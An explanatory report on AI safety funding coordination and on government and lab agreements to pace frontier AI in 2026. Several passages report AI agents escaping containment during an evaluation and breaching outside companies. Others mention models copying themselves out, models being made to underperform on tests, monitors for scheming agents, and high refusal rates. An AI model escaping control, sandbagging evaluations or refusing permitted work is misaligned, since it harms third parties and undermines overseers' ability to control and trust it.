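Honest safety work can also increase risk if people overestimate what it has achieved. Suppose the developer in the illustration believes that *k* has doubled when it is still 1. The developer raises its pace to 0.2, and the chance of an accident becomes 4%, twice what it would be if the method had worked.

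Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that organisations can drift into this kind of mistake without anyone acting in bad faith. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had recorded damage to rubber seals on earlier shuttle flights. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern when a company treats passed tests and uneventful releases as evidence that its next, more capable model will be safe.

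Barkett and colleagues also compare AI companies' control of their own safety tests with Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of the safety work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and two of the aircraft later crashed. Because the cases were all chosen from well-known disasters, they can show how false reassurance develops but not how often it leads to disaster. A fair test would also include organisations that relied on similar evidence and had no disaster.

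The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face had escaped containment during an evaluation, so a model can do harm before its tests are finished. The incident also gave OpenAI and other developers evidence of a danger they might otherwise have underestimated.

Accurate tests can correct false reassurance. If the developer in the illustration learned from a test that *k* was still 1, it would have reason to return to a pace of 0.1, which would cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. So research can slow a developer down by making a danger clearer, though it might speed the developer up if it only makes the technology safer. Tests could also help rivals agree on how serious a danger is, making the most optimistic company less likely to press ahead alone.

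But a developer has to be able to act on the warning. *Against racing to AGI* notes that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, which is far less useful if competition makes it impossible for developers to hold back. It adds that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do safety work with AI systems of a given ability before stronger systems replace those. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more caution gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. A warning might therefore work better if the first company to heed it can prove that it has.

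There are more public records of safety warnings than of companies slowing down in response. Companies have kept releasing new models even though British government testers keep finding safety gaps, but the tests may have led them to fix some gaps or delay some releases. Checking this would require comparing a company's release plans from before a test with what it did afterwards, and companies rarely publish those plans.

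## How do funders and researchers coordinate, and what has it achieved?

Funders and researchers have agreed on lists of research topics, set up a few common funds and developed a workable method for choosing grants together. These joint processes will handle only about $120 million of philanthropic money in 2026, roughly 6% of what funders expect to give. There are signs that choosing grants together has changed which groups get money, but it is too early to say whether it has improved the research.

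### Maps of the research

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore to agree on what safety research should cover. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts technical work into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. It also identifies research that rival companies and countries could share because all of them would benefit.

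The International AI Safety Report is broader in scope. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the group of about 100 experts who write it, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The editions of January 2025 and February 2026 review the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but by design they make no policy recommendations.

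Neither document ranks research topics or says who should work on them. Almost any technical project fits somewhere in the Singapore Consensus, so a funder could cite it in support of nearly any grant. That breadth probably made agreement easier, since a ranking would have placed some participants' fields below others. Such documents can still show newcomers where the gaps are, but they don't help when two funders agree that a project is important and each waits for the other to pay for it.

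### Common funds

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Backers now include OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funders, and the AI Security Institute puts the total at £27 million. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and announced 60 grantees, which is about one in 13 of all applicants and more than half of those invited to write a full proposal.

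OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money has no influence on selection and only pays for more projects that experts have already vetted. This is a strong practical argument for pooling, because the field is short of grantmakers and a donor who funds more proposals from an existing list doesn't need any. But the list can run out of good proposals. If the 60 grants used the whole £27 million, they averaged £450,000, and funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at that size would have taken only about £18 million more.

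OpenAI also proposes that companies do the research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, while outsiders explore ideas that don't depend on the companies' assumptions. The project's grants, usually between £50,000 and £1 million, cover subjects including complexity theory, cryptography and cognitive science. Delaney and colleagues similarly urged outside funders to support different approaches from the companies. The arrangement also suits OpenAI, because grants for subjects like complexity theory pose little threat to it.

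Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, partly to support independent tests of their models. With help from Jaan Tallinn and three foundations, they raised just over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants, chosen from over 100 proposals and worth more than $5 million in total. Among the grantees, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio is testing whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.

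The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Forum then took over, so the companies' own association now runs a fund meant to support independent scrutiny of those companies. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. There is no sign of new contributions, and the fund seems to be closing as its money runs out.

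Funders can also share a call for proposals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a collaboration with Macroscopic, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. It promises a final decision within eight weeks. Humanity AI, an initiative of ten philanthropies, also offers $10 million through its *Open Call for Proposals*, but for community-led work on education, jobs and the arts, most of which falls outside AI safety.

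### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) pools evaluators' judgement more than funders' money. Its "S-process" (short for "simulation process") lets a funder draw on several evaluators without requiring them to agree. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) and later announcements describe the process.

1. For each application, every evaluator states how much good another dollar would do at each size of grant. The value normally falls as the grant grows.
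2. An algorithm lets the evaluators take turns giving out money. On each turn, an evaluator's money goes to the application where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good, counting what others have already given.
3. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their numbers.
4. The funder rates the evaluators in the same way, by stating how useful it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
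5. The funder looks at the resulting grants and can adjust them.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each direct $200,000. The table shows how much good each thinks a project's first and second $100,000 would do.

| Project | Ana, first $100,000 | Ana, second | Ben, first $100,000 | Ben, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Theory group | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Training course | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

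If Ana and Ben acted separately, each would give $100,000 to the monitoring tool. Ana would give the rest of her money to the theory group, and Ben would give the rest of his to the training course. The tool would get $200,000, although neither of them sees much use for the second $100,000.

In the S-process, Ana and Ben take turns giving, say, $1,000 at a time. Both fund the tool first. Once each has given it $50,000, another dollar there is worth little to either of them, so Ana moves on to the theory group and Ben to the training course. When the money runs out, the tool has $100,000 and the other two have $150,000 each. The total good done rises from 19 to 20.5 by Ana's values, and from 17 to 18.5 by Ben's.

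Ben never had to be persuaded that the theory group was worth funding. In this system a project needs one enthusiastic evaluator, not a majority, and this happens often in practice. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve evaluators: six in a main track and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom. Of the 88 grants listed, 30 came entirely from one track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was recommended for $1.6 million, of which the main track supplied only $46,000. (The institute's president, Nate Soares, was one of the main track's evaluators, so it is reassuring that nearly all the money came from elsewhere.)

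SFF also adds a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's values. In 2025 it directed $3.6 million and supplied almost three quarters of the grant to the research nonprofit FAR AI, but gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This is roughly what one would expect from a committee, which would favour groups that many people quite like over groups that a few people love. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated evaluator also holds back money when others have already given enough.

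The funder still has a great deal of power, because it decides whose judgement counts. SFF expected the freedom and fairness tracks to direct between $2 million and $4 million each. The three freedom evaluators ended up directing $14 million, and the three fairness evaluators $1.8 million.

### Did joint choice change who got money?

The 2026 round offers the best evidence so far, because Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. Both men contributed to 70 of the 115 entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants. Moskovitz gave the most, $3.0 million of his $29 million, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which had faced a major shortfall after his foundation narrowed its giving. He also gave $166,000 to a network for research on agent foundations, a subject the foundation had mostly stopped supporting.

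Some of Moskovitz's money has gone back to kinds of work that his foundation dropped. The S-process may not have caused this, since he may have joined because he already wanted to support such groups and preferred to let other people choose them. Even then, the process was useful because it let him fund them without hiring new staff or reversing the foundation's policy.

SFF also tries to attract outside donors. In 2025, $9.7 million of its recommendations, or 28%, were matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people give too. Applicants who accepted these terms got a boost in the algorithm. Matching can make a group less dependent on one donor, but some of the outside money would probably have gone to other safety groups otherwise.

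### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped develop the S-process software, opened its own version to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Lightcone's chief executive, Oliver Habryka, explains in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) that funders can rank projects themselves or defer to evaluators, and that those who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

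For example, suppose one funder has $10 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and wants to give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, so the larger funder pays about $67,000 and the smaller one about $33,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

This rule responds to the giver's dilemma that GiveWell described or, as Lightcone Commons puts it, to every donor's wish to give last. Splitting the cost weakens the reason to wait but doesn't remove it, since a funder could leave a popular project off its list and let the others pay. But participants can see one another's rankings by default, and everyone may revise their plans when someone else does. The round ends only when all funders approve their final allocations. Anyone who then fails to pay within two months is barred from future rounds.

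To avoid being the only funder, Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round on condition that others put in another $10 million. At the launch, the others had tentatively offered about $14 million, including $5 million from Moskovitz and about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The first round's grants have now been decided, and in November Manifund estimated the total at $45 million, nearly twice the roughly $24 million first offered. The grants are too new to have produced any research.

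Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct. In the LessWrong version of *lightcone commons*, Habryka tells them to expect at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 hours each round. Someone who directs $2 million would earn $40,000 for perhaps 70 hours, which should attract able people to a job the field has trouble filling. But the pay depends on winning funders' trust, not on how the grants turn out, and an evaluator could win that trust either by judging grants well or by being well known and agreeing with the funders.

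Habryka has also dropped several of SFF's requirements. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and matching pledges get no special treatment. This should save time and let evaluators stick to what they know. But a good proposal on an unfashionable subject may get only a first screening.

### Regranting and informal contact

In regranting, a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets them make grants independently. This is fast and uses knowledge that a central office may lack, but two regrantors can easily fund the same project or both overlook another.

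The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines regranting with joint decisions. People with "speculation grant" budgets can send money early, and the evaluators take those grants into account later. In 2025, $6.2 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended had already reached recipients this way. The share was slightly higher in 2024, at $4.0 million of $19.0 million, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

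Early grants exceeded the evaluators' later recommendations by only $0.6 million in 2025, about 9% of the money sent early. This suggests that the fast decisions mostly matched the slower ones, although evaluators may have rated a group more highly because someone had already funded it.

Under Lightcone Commons, if a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project also receives funding in the next round, the $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors whose projects receive this later funding can keep giving, while the others gradually run out of money.

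Large funders also talk to one another, but these conversations rarely leave a record. One partial exception is a list of questions that Austin Chen of Manifund wrote for a strategy summit in October 2026 and later published with comments from about five people. Funders also share applications. Lightcone Commons imports them from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so one proposal can reach several funders. When one funder supplies most of the money, calling to ask what it plans to fund may prevent more duplication than any algorithm, but nobody can count the duplicate grants that such calls have prevented.

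### Cooperation between companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results. On one set of factual questions, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall.

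The exercise cost little and gave each company a check it hadn't designed. But the models had already been released, so the exercise couldn't have prevented the release of a dangerous one, and neither company had to fix what the other found. The relationship was also fragile. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to its models for breaking its terms of service.

Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK institute, urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. A developer that follows this advice could fall behind if a rival gets better performance from a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

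Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate organisation that develops SFF's grant-making software, is now offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier developers before they deploy new models. Staff from one company would help inspect another under independent supervision, looking for security problems such as a model escaping from its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they breached Hugging Face. Tallinn will put in $5 million and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. Even the full prize would be small for companies of this size, so the prize will probably work only if they already see some benefit in being inspected.

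### How much money goes through shared processes?

| Process | Who makes the final choice | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SFF main round, 2026 | Two funders, advised by evaluators | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Each funder, with or without evaluators | $45 million (estimate) |
| Astralis and Macroscopic call | Astralis, in collaboration with Macroscopic | about $10 million |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | £27 million ($36 million) |
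| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | just over $10 million |

The top three rows cover philanthropic money for 2026 and total $119 million. That is 6% of the $1.85 billion funders expect to give this year, or 14% of the $840 million in the cautious count. SFF's $35 million was also about 6% of the 2025 total, so joint processes have grown roughly as fast as philanthropy overall.

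Funders acting alone can commit larger sums. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, which Stan puts at $36 million, is as large as the whole Alignment Project. The OpenAI Foundation has committed at least $1 billion over a year across all its causes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Coefficient Giving and Astralis also pool money from outside donors, but their own staff choose the grants, so the pooling doesn't add a second judgement about what to fund.

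A small share of funding going through joint processes isn't necessarily a problem, since Coefficient Giving can avoid duplicating its own grants without an algorithm. Choosing grants jointly matters more for the roughly $850 million that all other funders expect to give in 2026, about 14% of which goes through one of these processes.

### What coordination costs

Joint rounds can be slow. Lightcone Commons decides every three months, announces its recommendations two months after each deadline and aims to pay within another month. A group that applies the day after a deadline could wait six months for its money, about as long as Lightcone says an ordinary charitable grant takes. Direct grants are meant to shorten the wait to a week or two for most successful applicants, but the first round included few direct grants.

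The fees are a smaller problem. Evaluators and the platform together charge up to 5% on top of each grant, or about $2.3 million on $45 million. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator can finish a round in two or three hours, while one who wants to judge the applications personally needs about 50. For a donor with no staff, using the platform is probably cheaper than setting up a foundation.

A fund whose reviewers have to agree is more likely to be too cautious than the S-process is. Lightcone Commons gives nobody a veto over other people's grants, which exposes it to the unilateralist's curse. The danger is smaller than in the model by Bostrom and colleagues, because funders can read one another's objections before making a grant, though they are free to ignore them.

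These processes do little to correct shared blind spots. Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz were evaluators for both SFF in 2025 and the first round of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both. Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and is one of its evaluators, and his organisation is one of SFF's larger grantees. A group that these few people misjudge therefore gets fewer second chances than the number of funding rounds suggests.

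These funders may also share a financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. One commenter cited an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude of a 10% chance that the leading companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and would have guessed higher. If that happened, SFF and Lightcone Commons could shrink together, however well they split the funding between them. The Alignment Project is better protected because governments provide part of its money, although OpenAI provides a fifth.

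## Can governments and developers agree on rules and pace, and does safety research help?

By December 2026 the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace, but no agreement obliged any of them to slow down. Safety research can help detect broken promises and provide stronger evidence of danger. Only governments can punish developers for breaking their promises, and they don't need developers to agree first.

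### Why pace is harder to agree on than research

If a funder breaks a promise to split the cost of a grant, the other funders lose some money and can see what happened. A developer that secretly breaks a promise to slow down may gain a lead worth billions of dollars, and its rivals may not find out until it releases the result. Non-participants also matter more in agreements between developers. Five funders who share their plans benefit even if a sixth doesn't join, but if five developers slow down, a sixth that doesn't may take the lead.

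Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate: they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by exploiting a cautious rival, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Small changes in the payoffs can make developers more willing to slow down. In the earlier assurance game between developers A and B, each should slow only if it thinks the probability that the other will slow is above two thirds. Raising the payoff for mutual slowing from 4 to 5 lowers that threshold to one half. Raising the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1, cutting the payoff for racing past a slow rival from 3 to 2, or cutting the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 would each have the same effect. If all four payoffs change together, a developer should slow as long as there is any chance that its rival will.

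Trust is hard to build because each company knows far more about its unreleased models than its rivals or any government does. A company that has fallen behind might call for a slowdown so it can catch up, and one that is ahead might call for rules that keep newcomers out. Outsiders can't easily distinguish these motives from real concern about safety.

States have the same problem, and no court has authority over them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.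 If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei worries more about slowing alone, while Lifland worries more about a race that nobody stops.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) is more pessimistic than either. It classes AI development as a "structural tragedy", which requires five conditions: several independent parties, a yes-or-no choice that harms others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, a better result for everyone if all cooperate, and serious obstacles to enforcement. When all five hold, cooperation is unlikely almost by definition, because they describe a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is hard to enforce.

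The main question is whether AI developers are in that position. A company that would slow down if its rivals did is not. Bank runs, one of Dasdan's examples, don't fit well either. In the standard economic model, a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank does best by leaving it there too, which is why deposit insurance can prevent a run. Dasdan also points to the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands while diplomats discussed limits on such weapons. But countries at war are a poor guide to how companies under the same government would behave.

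### One global body or many smaller arrangements?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to compare a single international body with a patchwork of smaller ones. A single body has more political weight and saves governments from sending delegates to many overlapping forums, which poorer countries struggle to afford. But it is slow to set up and hard to reform, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. The paper concludes that a well-designed central body would be better than fragmentation, but that a badly designed one could be worse because governments would be stuck with it.

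The time it takes to set up an international body is a bigger drawback in AI than in most fields. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. Developers would release several generations of AI models in that time.

Isaak Mengesha's *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* therefore argues for starting small, with national schemes, agreements between two countries, or groups of companies. Their procedures would need to be compatible enough to join up later. But a small agreement leaves out the rivals that make its members nervous. This is a bigger problem for agreements to slow AI development than for agreements to share warnings, where each new member adds something.

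### What happens when prevention fails?

Mengesha focuses mainly on a gap in the safety policies that developers publish. These policies specify which test results would make a company add safeguards or withhold a model. They include little about how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together after something went wrong. For example, if a model copied itself out of its developer's systems but couldn't improve itself, it isn't clear who would have to warn whom, or who would shut down what.

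Other dangerous fields have agreed on procedures in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying incidents, so they don't have to argue about definitions during an emergency.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", which would work as follows.

1. An independent panel with rotating members chooses a set of emergencies.
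2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that states what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
4. Exercises and real incidents lead the panel to revise the emergencies.

Governments could reward companies that have good plans with lighter regulation, public computing time or contracts. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when a trigger in its plan was met.

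OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026 and, according to Axios, also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. With an agreed procedure, all three companies could have known what to expect from one another.

But nobody has tried the registry, and Mengesha concedes that it could fail in several ways. The panel might choose the wrong emergencies, companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and everyone might feel safer than they should. The bond would also be hard to enforce, because somebody has to prove that the trigger was met, and the company that would lose the money holds most of the evidence. The registry would prepare people for accidents, but it wouldn't slow the competition that may make them more frequent.

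### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Governments can already use the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to make their test results easier to compare, but the network can't inspect a company or delay a model. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and includes the British and American institutes but not China.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked only for the tools that a slowdown would need. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and offered to help with work led by the US government.

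On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress in a first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours. The headline of PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said that "Trump and Congress are not rushing to act". On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

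The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training, and to support independent tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the signatories promise to work on common methods of evaluation and on sharing warnings about serious incidents. The text contains no limit on the pace of development, no deadline and no penalty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as weak.

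The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign the Paris Call. Cihon and colleagues expected negotiators to give up strict rules to gain wide membership, but the Paris Call had neither.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be very fast for a treaty, though perhaps not for a declaration like the one in Paris. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes a more modest step between the two main rivals, the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

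| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it | What it does about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | More than 1,200 AI company employees | Asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible |
| 12 September | Statements for a slower pace | Four biggest labs | States an intention |
| 29 September | White House accord | President Trump and six companies | Sets no limit |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | Requires a means of shutdown but no slowdown |
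| 23 November | Call for a global framework | UN Secretary-General | Leaves the content to governments |
| 30 November | Outline of a US law | Amodei | Would impose waiting periods if Congress passed it |

### Amodei's plan and the objections to it

Amodei's second essay, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), proposes a US law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. A model much more capable than earlier ones could not be used to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. States could go further than the federal law, and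 companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different idea the same day. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), they want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

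David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. He argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which large companies can afford and small ones can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $10 billion and 40% at one with $50 million.

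The objection is serious if the law covers small, specialised models, but Amodei wrote his proposals for frontier models, and Congress could exempt everything below a certain level of capability or training cost. The waiting period is an especially odd tool for regulatory capture because it would hold back whichever company had the best new model and give the others time to catch up. However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and an exemption could cover those too.

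Other critics think the plan does too little. Lifland's group estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait on every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that can do all AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own. If it kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the first kind of AI by about two weeks and the second by about four. Amodei says Anthropic delayed its next model's main training run by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this gains only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime.

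These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. But a simpler calculation also suggests that 14-day waits would add little time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would delay that AI by 84 days, or less if any work continued during them.

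### How research can make agreement possible

Rivals are more likely to accept a limit if they agree on when it should apply. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal to link joint pauses to shared tests, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Developers would still have to agree on what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

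Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that such vagueness makes people cooperate less. In the games that Mengesha describes, players must jointly contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even though everyone understands the stakes. AI developers have no agreed danger point, so research that narrowed down where it lies could do more for cooperation than another declaration.

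Evidence of danger can also change what a company wants. After the July breach, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, Axios reported, and he began to talk about pacing AI development. This is one of the few public cases in which a developer slowed down because of a warning. However, the warning was a break-in at other companies, and a test result alone might not have had the same effect.

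Research can probably help most with verification. Suppose two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats every month. Each gets 4 if both go slowly and 2 if both race, but a developer that cheats by racing while its rival goes slowly gets 5. Once the rival notices, it races forever. If developers value next month's payoff at 90% of this month's, cheating is worthwhile only if the rival needs 11 months or more to notice. If they value it at 70%, perhaps because AI is advancing quickly and they think the race will soon be decided, cheating is worthwhile even if the rival needs only four months, so inspectors have to detect it sooner.

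Monitoring systems also have to be accurate. If a system wrongly accuses each of two honest developers in 5% of months, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 71%. An agreement that ended at the first accusation would probably not last a year.

The proposed limits on pace differ in what inspectors would have to check.

| Limit | What inspectors need to see | How a developer might get round it |
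|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a new model helps with AI research | Records of which models staff and AI agents use | Describe the new model as only slightly better |
| No crossing of a capability threshold without proven safeguards | Results of tests that everyone trusts | Make the model do badly on the test |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Lists of chips and records of their use | Present research as product work, or hide a data centre |

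Lifland prefers caps on computing power to thresholds, and caps do seem easier to police, because chips are physical objects that can be counted. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for forbidden training, checking 300 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time, however many chips the company had. Researchers still need reliable ways to tell what a chip has been doing without exposing the owner's secrets. Random checks also work only on chips that inspectors know about, so inspectors would need sales records or satellite images to find an undeclared data centre.

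### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two agreements from late 2026 allow outsiders to do some of this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

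OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR works inside both companies. In principle it could tell each of them whether the other was keeping a promise without revealing how it knew, which is what two rivals that distrust each other need. But the companies have not made each other a binding promise about pace, so METR has no such promise to check. Either company could presumably also end its arrangement with METR, since no law requires it, though Amodei's proposed law would.

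METR's first results show the value and limits of this access. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider without this access could hardly have made that correction. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

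### How research can fail to help

Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sincere, but it is a problem for any agreement on pace. The facts most likely to convince a rival that progress is dangerously fast are often the ones that would help the rival keep up. When those facts are redacted, readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which a government in Beijing or a competitor that suspects a trick may not trust.

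A test also becomes less informative once a rule depends on it. A developer whose model scores just above a danger threshold has a strong incentive to run the test again under different conditions, or to train the model until it passes. Keeping the questions secret helps, but it makes the result harder for others to check. Lifland thinks disputes over which models to block are unavoidable even without cheating, because the science of assessing risk is still weak. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to let companies judge their own risks.

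Research can also take the place of rules. The Paris Call and the White House accord mostly cover tests, audits and information sharing, which companies can support without slowing down. A company can fund better tests for years while arguing that it is too early for limits. This can happen without bad faith, because more research is the one thing all sides can easily accept.

Amodei relies partly on a different mechanism, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and competitors copy it. He offers only his own experience with recruits as evidence, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that are visible and cheap. It is much less plausible for slowing down, which loses a company revenue and customers. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages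 others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices.

Mengesha notes that Anthropic's promises allowed it to weaken its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. That protects Anthropic from having to slow down alone, but it also means the least careful developer can lower the standard for others.

### Do governments need developers to agree first?

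A law can change developers' incentives without their consent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that slowing alone has a payoff of 0. A fine of more than 2 for not slowing would then make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed 4. Research on verification therefore helps regulators, even if it persuades no developers, because better detection reduces the fine needed.

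Governments regulate aircraft and medicines without asking manufacturers to agree on the risks first, which weakens the claim that rules must wait for a consensus on how dangerous AI is. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. A law negotiated mainly with those two companies would deserve some of Sacks's suspicion. Amodei says universal compliance is possible only if the law requires it.

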